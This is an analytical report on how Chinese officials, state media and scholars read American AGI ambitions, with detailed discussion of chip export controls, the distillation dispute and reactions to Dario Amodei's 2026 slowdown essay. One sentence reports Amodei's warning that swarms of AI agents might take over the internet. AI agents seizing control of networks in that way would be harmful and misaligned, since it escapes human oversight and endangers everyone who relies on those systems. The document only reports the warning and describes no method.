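# How Chinese officials, state media and scholars read American ambitions for artificial general intelligence

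## The American policies at issue and the Chinese voices that judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Several American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, aim to build AGI, and since 2022 officials in Washington have treated a lead over China in AI as a matter of national security. Chinese ministries, newspapers and scholars have published a good deal about what they think the United States wants from AGI. Some think it wants to hold China back, others that it wants to stay dominant over every country, and others that it wants a lead no rival could close. Still others think the Americans have simply taken a different technical approach, with dangers that China shares.

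In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" and urged Washington to reach superintelligence before Beijing. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In 2025 the Trump administration began to speak of American dominance in AI, especially in its AI Action Plan of July, and in November it launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI in the Department of Energy's laboratories. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit on a plan for official talks on AI.

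These steps rested on different ideas of AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race narrative, attributes three linked beliefs to Biden's officials: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would hold a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance. Those beliefs would justify keeping chips from China even at a high commercial cost. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Chinese analysts writing in 2023 and in late 2025 were therefore reading different American statements, and a change in Chinese commentary may only reflect a change in Washington.

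### Containment, hegemony and decisive advantage

Containment (遏制) is the claim that the United States aims to slow or block China's development. A writer making this claim has to name China as the target and describe the American measure as a means of holding it back, so a complaint that chip controls disrupt trade does not qualify. Hegemony (霸权) is the claim that the United States aims to keep its first place and set the rules for every country, not only China. The writer therefore has to discuss other countries, such as allies under pressure or poorer countries that must buy from the United States. Decisive advantage has the strictest test. The writer has to claim that Washington wants AGI in order to gain a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals and keep them from catching up. Saying that AI makes a nation stronger is not enough.

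One measure can support more than one of these readings. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, two researchers on Chinese AI policy, point out in The Wire China that Biden's "diffusion rule" limited access to American technology for countries worldwide. A single Chinese editorial can call the rule containment, because it closes indirect routes by which chips reach China, and hegemony, because it leaves every third country dependent on an American licence.

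Chinese writers' vocabulary is a poor guide to which reading they hold, so classification should depend on whom they think Washington is acting against, and to what end. *Occidental Fall*, Czin and Matthias's survey of Chinese writing on American decline, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called American export controls "hegemonic bullying". The word "hegemonic" belongs to the second reading, but if the controls fall on China, the grievance belongs to the first. According to the survey, Chinese commentators diagnosed "hegemonic decay" when Biden built up alliances, and the decline of hegemony again when Trump neglected them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese strategists are once more debating whether American hegemony is in irreversible decay.

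Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist at Peking University, comes closer to reading American ambitions purely as a bid for hegemony. In January 2025 he told Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, that a "U.S.-dominated narrative" presents data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot pass. He argues that this harms other countries in general, because their companies lose confidence and invest less, capital flows to America, and the gap widens. But he does not think the American lead is permanent and considers China "fully capable" of seizing the initiative, so he does not allege a decisive American advantage.

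Chinese observers can think that the Americans believe in a decisive advantage from AGI without sharing that belief. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers remain unconvinced that AGI is imminent. Such an adviser can still think that Washington is chasing an unbeatable lead, but will think that no such lead is there to be won. Other writers take AGI seriously without attributing any plan to Washington. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article for the Chinese army's newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) plainly take the technology seriously and tell officers to guard against an adversary's surprise strike with it. But in that warning they name no country and describe no American plan, so the article is evidence about military thinking on AGI and only weak evidence about how the army reads American intent.

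### Who speaks with what authority

The basic rule for ranking Chinese sources is that a comment carries the authority of the body that issues it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) sets out this rule, which came from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics.

Leaders' speeches and Party documents carry the most authority. In April 2025 Xi led the Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior officials, in a study session on AI. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) gave the official account, which stressed self-reliance and applications. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that the account does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Such texts show which wording lower officials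 have to repeat, but they are much less useful as evidence of what leaders privately believe. Xi spoke about the decline of the West in a 2023 speech that the Party journal *Qiushi* published only in January 2025, and Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* says it is unclear whether he thinks American decline is permanent or merely finds the theme useful at home. The leadership's silence on AGI is even harder to interpret, since it may mean indifference or only that leaders have not agreed on a position.

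Ministry spokespeople come next, and they respond much faster. The day after Washington announced the chip controls, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson gave the government's position on the record, telling reporters that the measures would backfire and isolate the United States. Spokespeople can also avoid a question. When asked in 2024 about American decline, Foreign Ministry officials answered that China "will not gamble on the United States losing". Czin and Matthias observe that this leaves open whether the officials believe the United States is declining.

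Xinhua, the state news agency, and *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, publish both official texts and their own commentary, and readers abroad often confuse the two. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the Party's Central Committee. Articles under the pen name Zhong Sheng, a homophone for "voice of China", come from the paper's international staff and rank lower. How much lower is disputed. Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese foreign policy, first classed them as quasi-authoritative and later as at best a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source. They are useful because they make arguments. The Lowy Institute describes Zhong Sheng commentaries from 2025 that linked the American tariffs of the Smoot-Hawley Act to economic recession and quoted American critics of Trump's trade policy. Signed articles carry only their authors' authority, even in an official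 paper. Rong and Hu's article appeared on page 7 of the army's newspaper, in a forum section. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large computer wargaming system, so the article is senior opinion but not a statement of doctrine.

*Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper under *People's Daily*, is the source that foreign reporters quote most carelessly. In late 2016 a *Guardian* headline presented one of its editorials as "state media" wanting China to plan to take Taiwan by force. Miller considers nothing in the paper authoritative, because it is a commercial publication and does not speak for *People's Daily*. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, still finds it useful, because early commentary of this kind indicates domestic pressure that the government allows and marks the bounds of acceptable debate. A *Global Times* article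 on an "American AI hegemony" would therefore show that the charge is permitted and probably popular, but it would not be evidence of policy.

Institutes under ministries are close to power but do not speak for it. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is the in-house think-tank of the Ministry of State Security, and it published an article declaring that the world was entering a new multipolar reality in 2025. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) has a similar relationship to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University writes that state-adjacent experts usually study the features of a new technology, weigh its gains and risks, and prescribe how regulators should guide it. Such papers show what advisers are presenting to officials, but outsiders must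 wait to see what the ministry does before they can tell whether the officials agree.

Scholars at university centres have more room to disagree. In *Chinese Views on Global Governance Since 2008–9*, Swaine found criticism of the official insistence on state sovereignty among scholars but not in official texts. The leaders stated the themes, Zhong Sheng added arguments and sharper words about the West, and the scholars added detail and dispute. For Chinese views of American AGI policy, this means that the most detailed sources have the least authority. Scholars also have their own interests. Zhu favours an approach that needs little data, so the claim that America has oversold data and chips helps his own programme. He also sits on a national political advisory body and directs an institute with ministry backing, so he is not an independent academic.

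Commercial technology media can show what Chinese readers are able to learn. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on more than 60 mainland media sources about four Western essays, including "Situational Awareness". The summaries were urgent and credible, but they often avoided the Party's control and competition between the United States and China. They are weak evidence on American motives because they tend to leave that subject out.

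Individual bloggers come last, though some are well placed. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that official Chinese statements on AGI are more cautious than the talk in the United States. Its writer has taken part in many dialogues among Chinese, American and European experts, so he can describe conversations that no ministry would publish, but he speaks only for himself. Not all bloggers are hostile to America. Zhu complains that "self-media", the personal news accounts on platforms such as WeChat, exaggerate American technological advantages.

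### One Chinese term, two English ones

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". It can therefore describe either a machine with the full range of human ability or a language model that both a factory and a hospital can use.

Specialists have disagreed about whether the Chinese term means the same as "AGI", and two of them have given both answers. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term refers to broadly capable AI, which may fall short of human ability or exceed it. They argued that because the Chinese puts "general" in front of "artificial intelligence", it loses the phrase "general intelligence" and its human associations. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang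 later told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that after thousands of documents they find the Chinese and English terms interchangeable, and that Chinese authors often put "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They added that Pei Wang, a colleague of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed the Chinese term for the concept that Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. This is good evidence that the two terms correspond, but it doesn't settle what a given official means by either, since an official can write "AGI" in parentheses and have a chatbot for tax offices in mind.

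Translators who always choose "AGI" make Chinese policy look like a race. Matthew Johnson, in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, cites, among other evidence, a 2023 competition in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 enterprises and came with a centre for integrating general AI with industry. The organisers are unlikely to have expected entrants to build a human-level mind. The English translator of Rong and Hu objects more broadly that much of Johnson's evidence fits better with reading the term as "general-purpose AI", and the translator is right at least about the competition.

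Translating the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI" can also hide references to AGI. In the army newspaper, the editor introduced AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, and Rong and Hu then used the English abbreviation throughout, so "general-purpose AI" would clearly have been a mistranslation. Zhu's usage is less clear-cut. CSET's translator chose "general purpose AI" and explained why in a note, but Zhu requires such a system to complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and act on its own values, which is much closer to AGI than to a versatile office tool.

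The ambiguity makes it difficult to say when Beijing first adopted the goal. Johnson finds the phrase in the State Council's AI plan of 2017. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* dates the first promotion of "general artificial intelligence systems" in a Politburo readout to April 2023, and ChinaTalk covered the same readout under the headline *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan of March 2026 the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, while an article in China-US Focus says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. These writers disagree more about meaning than about the documents. The new plan commits planners only to "explore" paths towards 通用人工智能, which Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's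 *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), translates as "artificial general intelligence" and Transformer translates as "general artificial intelligence". In the LessWrong thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant took the clause as a declaration, and another replied that misunderstandings "in both directions" would be common.

The choice of English word can also change how a Chinese text appears to interpret American intent. Zhu says that the American narrative has solidified the United States' dominance in 通用人工智能. If the term is translated as "general-purpose AI", he is protesting about markets, investment and prestige, a familiar complaint about hegemony. An English reader who sees "AGI" instead may think he is accusing America of locking in control of the last great technology. The first translation fits much better with the remedies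 he proposes, which are self-reliance and a different research programme.

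## Export controls and safety proposals read as containment

On 6 March 2023 Xi Jinping told private businesspeople and political advisers that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese leaders usually complain about "certain countries", so his naming the United States was striking. He was explaining why the economy had had a hard few years, not discussing AI. But Washington had restricted chip sales to China five months earlier, and officials and commentators have since described American AI policy in the same terms.

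People who see American policy as containment can make most of their case from American rules. Washington restricts advanced chips by destination, so a Chinese hospital needs the same licence as a Chinese missile laboratory. When Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, designed weaker ones that fell just under the limits, Washington changed the limits. In an interview that Fudan University in Shanghai published in August 2026, Cai Cuihong, who studies American policy there, said that officials in Trump's first term acted against particular firms and transactions, and that Biden's officials turned those measures into standing arrangements. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, extend the sequence to Trump's second term, which they say has made sanctions into a system. They still see considerable room for the two countries to work together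 on AI safety and on stopping the spread of AI weapons.

Li Yan of CICIR, the Ministry of State Security's think-tank, argues in an article carried by East View Press that Washington regards leadership in AI as central to its global position. In Li's account, blocking scientific and commercial exchange wins little support in America or abroad, so some Americans justify containment by portraying Chinese AI as a security threat. This claim is hard to disprove, because an official who sincerely feared Chinese military AI would say the same things as one who wanted a pretext.

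Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (March 2025) likens the American controls to CoCom, the committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. That month, Washington added 80 companies to its export blacklist, and Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) treated the additions as the old policy under a new name. The comparison may fit better than Global Times intended, because CoCom's members largely believed their military justification for an embargo that also served containment. American officials can likewise be telling the truth about military uses while the Chinese complaint is also correct.

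### What each rule did and how the ministries answered

The October 2022 rules required a licence, which Washington would normally refuse, for AI chips above set levels of computing power and data-transfer speed. They also covered the machines that make advanced chips and American engineers' help to advanced Chinese factories. The day after the rules were announced, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning warned that they would backfire. She also said that the United States was abusing export controls to block Chinese companies in order to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony". In December China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization, where it could argue about trade rules without discussing American motives.

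Nvidia had meanwhile built the A800 and H800, which kept most of the power of its best chips but moved data more slowly. In October 2023 the Biden administration rewrote the limits to cover them, and it extended the licence requirement to about forty other countries through which chips might reach China. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and of "unilateral bullying". In December 2024 Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted about 140 more companies, most of them Chinese. The ministry accused it of economic coercion, and a day later banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and weapons.

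The memory restriction seems to have hurt China. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* (September 2025) reports that Huawei's AI chips depended on foreign memory the company had stockpiled before the controls, and that Beijing was asking Washington to relax this rule.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 let eighteen close allies buy AI chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China and a few others shut out. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, the learned numbers that make a model work. The Commerce Ministry objected that Washington was interfering in third parties' normal trade with China. Because this complaint concerned China's customers and suppliers as well as China, it is partly about hegemony.

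Trump's officials withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. In the same announcement, they warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips, anywhere in the world, risked breaking American export law. China's Commerce Ministry said the United States was abusing export controls to contain and suppress China, and threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the warning. Of the steps in this sequence, this guidance fits the containment reading best, because it targeted a Chinese product in other countries' markets, while earlier rules withheld American products from China. American officials replied that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology, and they soon dropped the words "anywhere in the world".

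Washington then reversed course twice. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for it, which stopped sales, and in July it agreed to grant the licences. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the decision to resume sales angered national security experts in Washington. China's Commerce Ministry noted the change, urged Washington to drop its zero-sum thinking and keep removing restrictions, and added that suppression and containment led nowhere. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government took a quarter of the revenue. Asked about it, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said only that China favoured mutually beneficial cooperation. The US Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules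 in January 2026 and began to review H200 applications case by case. By then Beijing was discouraging some purchases of Nvidia chips, so its muted welcome may have had several causes.

The ministries' language followed American measures fairly closely. Officials accused Washington of containing and suppressing China when it targeted Huawei's chips, and responded blandly when it reopened sales. This suggests that they don't call every American action "containment" out of habit. But the bland replies came during trade talks, when Beijing had reason to be polite whatever it thought.

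In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two AI models it was already selling, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) recount that Anthropic took both models offline everywhere because it could not reliably check its users' nationality, and they compare the order to Cold War tactics. But the order shut out British and Japanese users as much as Chinese ones, so containment is a poor name for it. Hu Dingkun (2026) reads it more accurately on this point in *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的"超级反派"？*, a commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, the Science Ministry's newspaper. He says that Washington limits other countries' access to the best models to create a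 technology gap and keep first use for itself.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. American companies object when a rival violates their terms of service by sending their models large numbers of questions and training on the answers.

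The US government took up the dispute in the spring of 2026. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, which alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors based mainly in China and asked agencies and AI companies to share intelligence. It adds that both houses of Congress were advancing bills, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a body to coordinate their defences. The paper criticises Americans for relabelling a widely accepted technique, first as theft of intellectual property and then as a threat to national security.

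In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. A report by the Spanish agency EFE in the Paraguayan newspaper *ABC Color* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies that American authorities had accused. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation. It also said that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press report in the *Los Angeles Times*. EFE reports that the ministry also alleged a "double standard". *China Daily*'s *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) had made a similar charge in August, accusing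 Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models.

The ministry's answer is incomplete. Distillation is common, but that does not show that anyone may distil a competitor's model in breach of contract, and the American complaint is about the breach. The double standard would be a better defence if American companies had done the same to Chinese models. But many leading Chinese models are open, and their makers invite others to build on them, so the cases may not be comparable.

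The American side has weakened its own position by mixing questions of conduct with questions of nationality. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, said with evident pride that the company refused service to any firm with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it operated. That rule excludes even firms that have never distilled anything. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In the one it hoped for, policymakers tighten export controls and "disrupt China's distillation attacks", and America keeps its advantage in computing power. A Chinese reader would reasonably conclude that Anthropic sees action on distillation and chip controls as parts of the same policy.

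### Amodei's essay and the "Cold War playbook"

On 12 September 2026, days after the advisory, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow the improvement of their most capable models. He warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon endorsed the call. In a television interview the day after the essay appeared, Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" was that China might not slow down too.

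Amodei proposed holding China back while America slowed. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, act against distillation, and better protect model weights. He believed these steps would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He thought pacing AI development globally would eventually require China's cooperation, but under his plan America would have a longer lead by the time it asked.

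*Global Times* responded on Sunday. The Associated Press and Reuters called the piece an editorial, while Stan describes it as a commentary that circulated on WeChat. The Chinese text reprinted in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026) is credited to the *Global Times* social media account. The paper does not speak for the government in either an editorial or a commentary, so the difference matters little. But *Beijing Daily* is the newspaper of the city's Party committee, and its decision to reprint the piece suggests that the argument was welcome.

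Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* accepts that fast-moving AI brings security risks and may run out of control, and says that all of humanity faces these problems. It objects to the order of Amodei's steps, which are to choke off China, widen the gap, and only then offer conditional talks on slowing down together. The Chinese word for the choking is 卡脖子 ("to grip by the neck"), the usual expression for foreign control over technology that China cannot yet make. The article concludes that Amodei's essay is "in essence" a Cold War playbook. It also argues that his plan would fail because China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI and nobody can leave it out, and that trying to do so would raise the risk of losing control of AI everywhere.

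Some Western readers read Amodei the same way. In June The Decoder, a German technology news site, had described his earlier policy essay in almost the same terms, as a Cold War playbook for the AI age. It noted that he mainly imagined cooperation as an alliance of like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, says that Amodei contradicts himself by wanting both to gain China's cooperation and to hold it back. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thinks that companies gain by describing AI as more dangerous than it is. Liu argues that once governments believe a technology will decide the fate of nations, its maker becomes "strategic infrastructure", with a higher valuation and fewer rivals.

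Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, gives the most specific explanation. She says Chinese open models are improving quickly and compete with Anthropic's closed models on cost, performance and the loyalty of developers around the world. In her view, Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his company's advantage. The newspaper paraphrases her, so the emphasis may be the newspaper's.

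Her explanation fits the campaign against distillation very well, because distillation can help a cheaper competitor catch up. It fits the chip controls less well. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote in January 2025 that he had called for stronger controls a few weeks before DeepSeek's cheap models came close to the American frontier. He therefore wanted the controls before the competition that is supposed to explain them had become serious, though he may have seen it coming. A commercial motive would be a reason to distrust Amodei, but it would not show that the American government wants to contain China.

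The ministries' replies were much milder than the newspaper's. Guo Jiakun told reporters on Monday that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI and serve no one's interest. In the few lines of his remarks reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he neither accuses Washington of containment nor mentions hegemony. The tone was probably milder partly because Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later, with AI on the agenda.

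It is less clear whether the Commerce Ministry commented on the essay. Stan reports that the ministry called it "further proof" that America sought technological hegemony in AI, while the Associated Press connects the ministry's complaint about an American monopoly to the distillation advisory. The Associated Press's version is more plausible, since a ministry would normally respond to an advisory from three government agencies before it responded to a businessman's blog. If so, the charge of hegemony was a reply to Washington, and the ministry may not have commented on Amodei's essay.

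The sharpest official criticism came from the security services. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a later version of the Associated Press story, mentions an essay published the day after Amodei's in which a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. The earlier version mentions an article by the head of the Ministry of State Security, who urged faster work on a system for preventing AI security risks. This may well be the same text. If so, its author would share both Amodei's worry about dangerous AI and the newspaper's suspicion of American motives.

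The most developed Chinese argument against the proposed slowdown came from the commentator Li Yuhua and reached a wider audience through the business site Huxiu. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (2026) compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li expects Washington to invite China into a joint slowdown. If China declines, Americans will say that it rejects responsibility for global safety. If it accepts, inspectors will need model tests, ways to monitor computing power and outside verifiers. American companies already have standards for these, which would become the international template, and China would have agreed to rules that limit how fast it can catch up. In Li's account, the slowdown would also make Anthropic a kind of referee, give OpenAI a rest from ruinous spending and give Musk time for xAI to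 catch up.

The objection that a freeze favours whoever is ahead is stronger than the newspaper's, because it would hold even if every American involved were sincere. Amodei compared his proposed speed limits to the American and Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons, but Moscow entered those talks when it had roughly caught up in missiles. Beijing has long refused to join nuclear arms talks on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. These precedents suggest that widening the lead first would make Chinese agreement less likely. Anthropic argues the reverse in its 2028 scenarios, that America is most likely to engage China successfully on safety after it has defended its advantage in computing power.

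Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described Beijing's view to the Associated Press. If America wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting the computing power China needs to build it, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei proposed holding talks once the restrictions had worked, and Chinese critics could find nothing in the plan that China would gain before then.

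### Sorting the editorial's claims

The *Global Times* piece uses the words for containment and hegemony in one sentence, so it is useful for trying out the three definitions. The table also separates what the writer presents as a means from what the writer presents as an end.

| Claim in the piece | Against whom | Means or end | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines | China | Means | Containment |
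| Crack down on distillation | China | Means | Containment |
| Protect model weights from theft | China, by implication | Means | Containment, but weakly |
| Widen the gap, then negotiate conditionally | China | A step on the way | Containment |
| Curb China's AI development | China | End | Containment |
| Uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" | No other country named | End | Hegemony, in wording only |
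| Exclude China from global AI governance | China | End | Containment |

The claim of containment is weakest when applied to protecting model weights. Any company would guard its own files, and doing so does not deprive China of anything it had a right to.

The last three rows come from the writer's sentence on the "true purpose" of Amodei's plan. The Chinese text presents technological barriers and a monopoly over rules as the tools for curbing China's AI. It then adds upholding hegemony as a parallel phrase and, after "at the same time", excluding China from governance. The writer does not say that Washington curbs China to keep its hegemony, though a reader may well infer it. Mao Ning did say so in 2022, and Hu Dingkun came close in July 2026, when he wrote that some American politicians see China's progress as the chief challenge to American technological hegemony and demonise it to justify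 further containment.

*揭开"硅和平联盟"的虚伪面纱* (Zhong 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, has the same ambiguity. It is about Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, and carries the byline Zhong Yan (a different name from the Zhong Sheng of *People's Daily*). Zhong Yan describes the alliance's "real core" as containing China's AI and maintaining American technological hegemony, without saying which aim serves the other. But Zhong Yan discusses at length the countries that Washington is pressing to choose sides, which the *Global Times* writer does not. Under the definitions used here, Zhong Yan is therefore making a claim about hegemony, while the *Global Times* writer mostly just uses the word.

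The newspaper does not accuse America of seeking a decisive advantage. The phrase "geopolitical dominance" appears once, in the English version, as something Amodei fears China will achieve. The Chinese version says only that he fears China will use an American slowdown to overtake its rivals. A gap that leads to negotiations is also less than a lead that lets its holder dictate terms, because the other country in a negotiation can still refuse. The writer calls the whole attempt a delusion.

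The writer could have made the stronger accusation, that America was seeking a decisive advantage. Amodei had described the next three to five years as the period when AI matters most geopolitically, and the newspaper's own report quoted him on that the next day. In January 2025 he had gone further, arguing that if China could not get enough chips, America and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful models, and might turn that lead into a durable one. This is close to the definition of a decisive advantage. Perhaps the writer had not read this argument, or did not want to tell Chinese readers that the Americans might succeed. The writer may also have chosen containment because readers have known that accusation for years.

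### The American reply

Biden's officials denied they were containing China. They said the export rules announced in October 2022 were meant to keep sensitive technology with military uses from China's armed forces, intelligence agencies and security services. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, rejected Beijing's phrase "technology blockade" and said the measures covered a narrow slice of technology and a small number of countries intent on challenging America militarily.

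Most of the chips in cars, phones and household appliances stayed on sale, and the two countries kept trading on an enormous scale. Xi's "all-round" exaggerates the reach of the chip rules, though he was talking about more than chips. But the chips that Washington restricted are the ones companies use to train AI models for any purpose. American officials argued, reasonably, that they could not stop a chip from moving from a Chinese university to a Chinese weapons designer, so they had to keep it from both. Even a policy with a purely military purpose would therefore slow civilian AI throughout China, which gives Chinese officials some reason to find the distinction between military and civilian aims unhelpful.

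Sullivan had also given a broader reason himself. Discussing export controls in a speech three weeks before the October 2022 rules, he said that America used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This is the best single piece of evidence for the Chinese reading, stronger than anything in Amodei's essay, because Sullivan helped to make the policy. When the Commerce Department announced the diffusion rule in January 2025, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said that America led the world in AI and that it was critical to keep it that way.

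A country can keep a lead by advancing faster or by slowing its rival, and only the second is containment. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports, but he was arguing against a slowdown at home. Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Chinese newspapers quote such remarks as admissions, though taken alone they are compatible with simply trying to move faster. Sullivan's remark is stronger evidence of containment because he was explaining a policy of withholding things, and Amodei's is stronger because he said outright that he wanted to slow China down.

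Amodei does not make American policy, though, and in September 2026 Washington was not following his advice. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. Three months earlier, his Commerce Department had cut off the foreign users of Amodei's company. Xiang Ligang nevertheless argues that Amodei speaks for a current of opinion that includes some officials, and Li Yuhua makes the related point that Trump uses fear of China to shut down domestic debate about AI. They are right that Trump and Amodei, despite disagreeing about almost everything else here, both insist that China must not lead.

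The loosening of the controls is the hardest fact to reconcile with the containment reading. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, let the H20 back into China, and then allowed sales of the H200, which was far better than any chip Biden's rules had permitted. A government bent on all-round containment would not have done this over the protests of its own security experts. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 decision by saying that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology while America kept its best chips for itself. That describes a wish to keep China as a dependent customer, which is a different aim from stopping its development, though Chinese critics can cite it as proof of bad intentions. If containment covers both refusing to sell chips and selling them, the term is no use for predicting what Washington will do next.

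American policy since 2025 looks more like an unresolved dispute between people who want to hold China back and people who want to sell to it. The first group kept pressing for tighter controls after the H200 went on sale. In the spring of 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi in May, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with America's and further restrict China's access. Anthropic published its scenarios for 2028, which call for tighter controls, while the two men were meeting.

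## The language of dominance read as a bid for hegemony

People who accuse Washington of seeking hegemony can explain why it resumed selling chips to China more easily than people who accuse it of containment can, because a country that wants to stay first and set everyone's rules may have good reasons both to sell and to refuse. American officials have also made the hegemony accusation easy to make by calling their own goal "dominance."

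### What American officials have promised

Three days into his second term, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Elsewhere in the order he writes only of leadership, and he names no rival country. He takes the definition of AI from an existing statute. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, including a program that suggests films, so the order is not a declaration about AGI.

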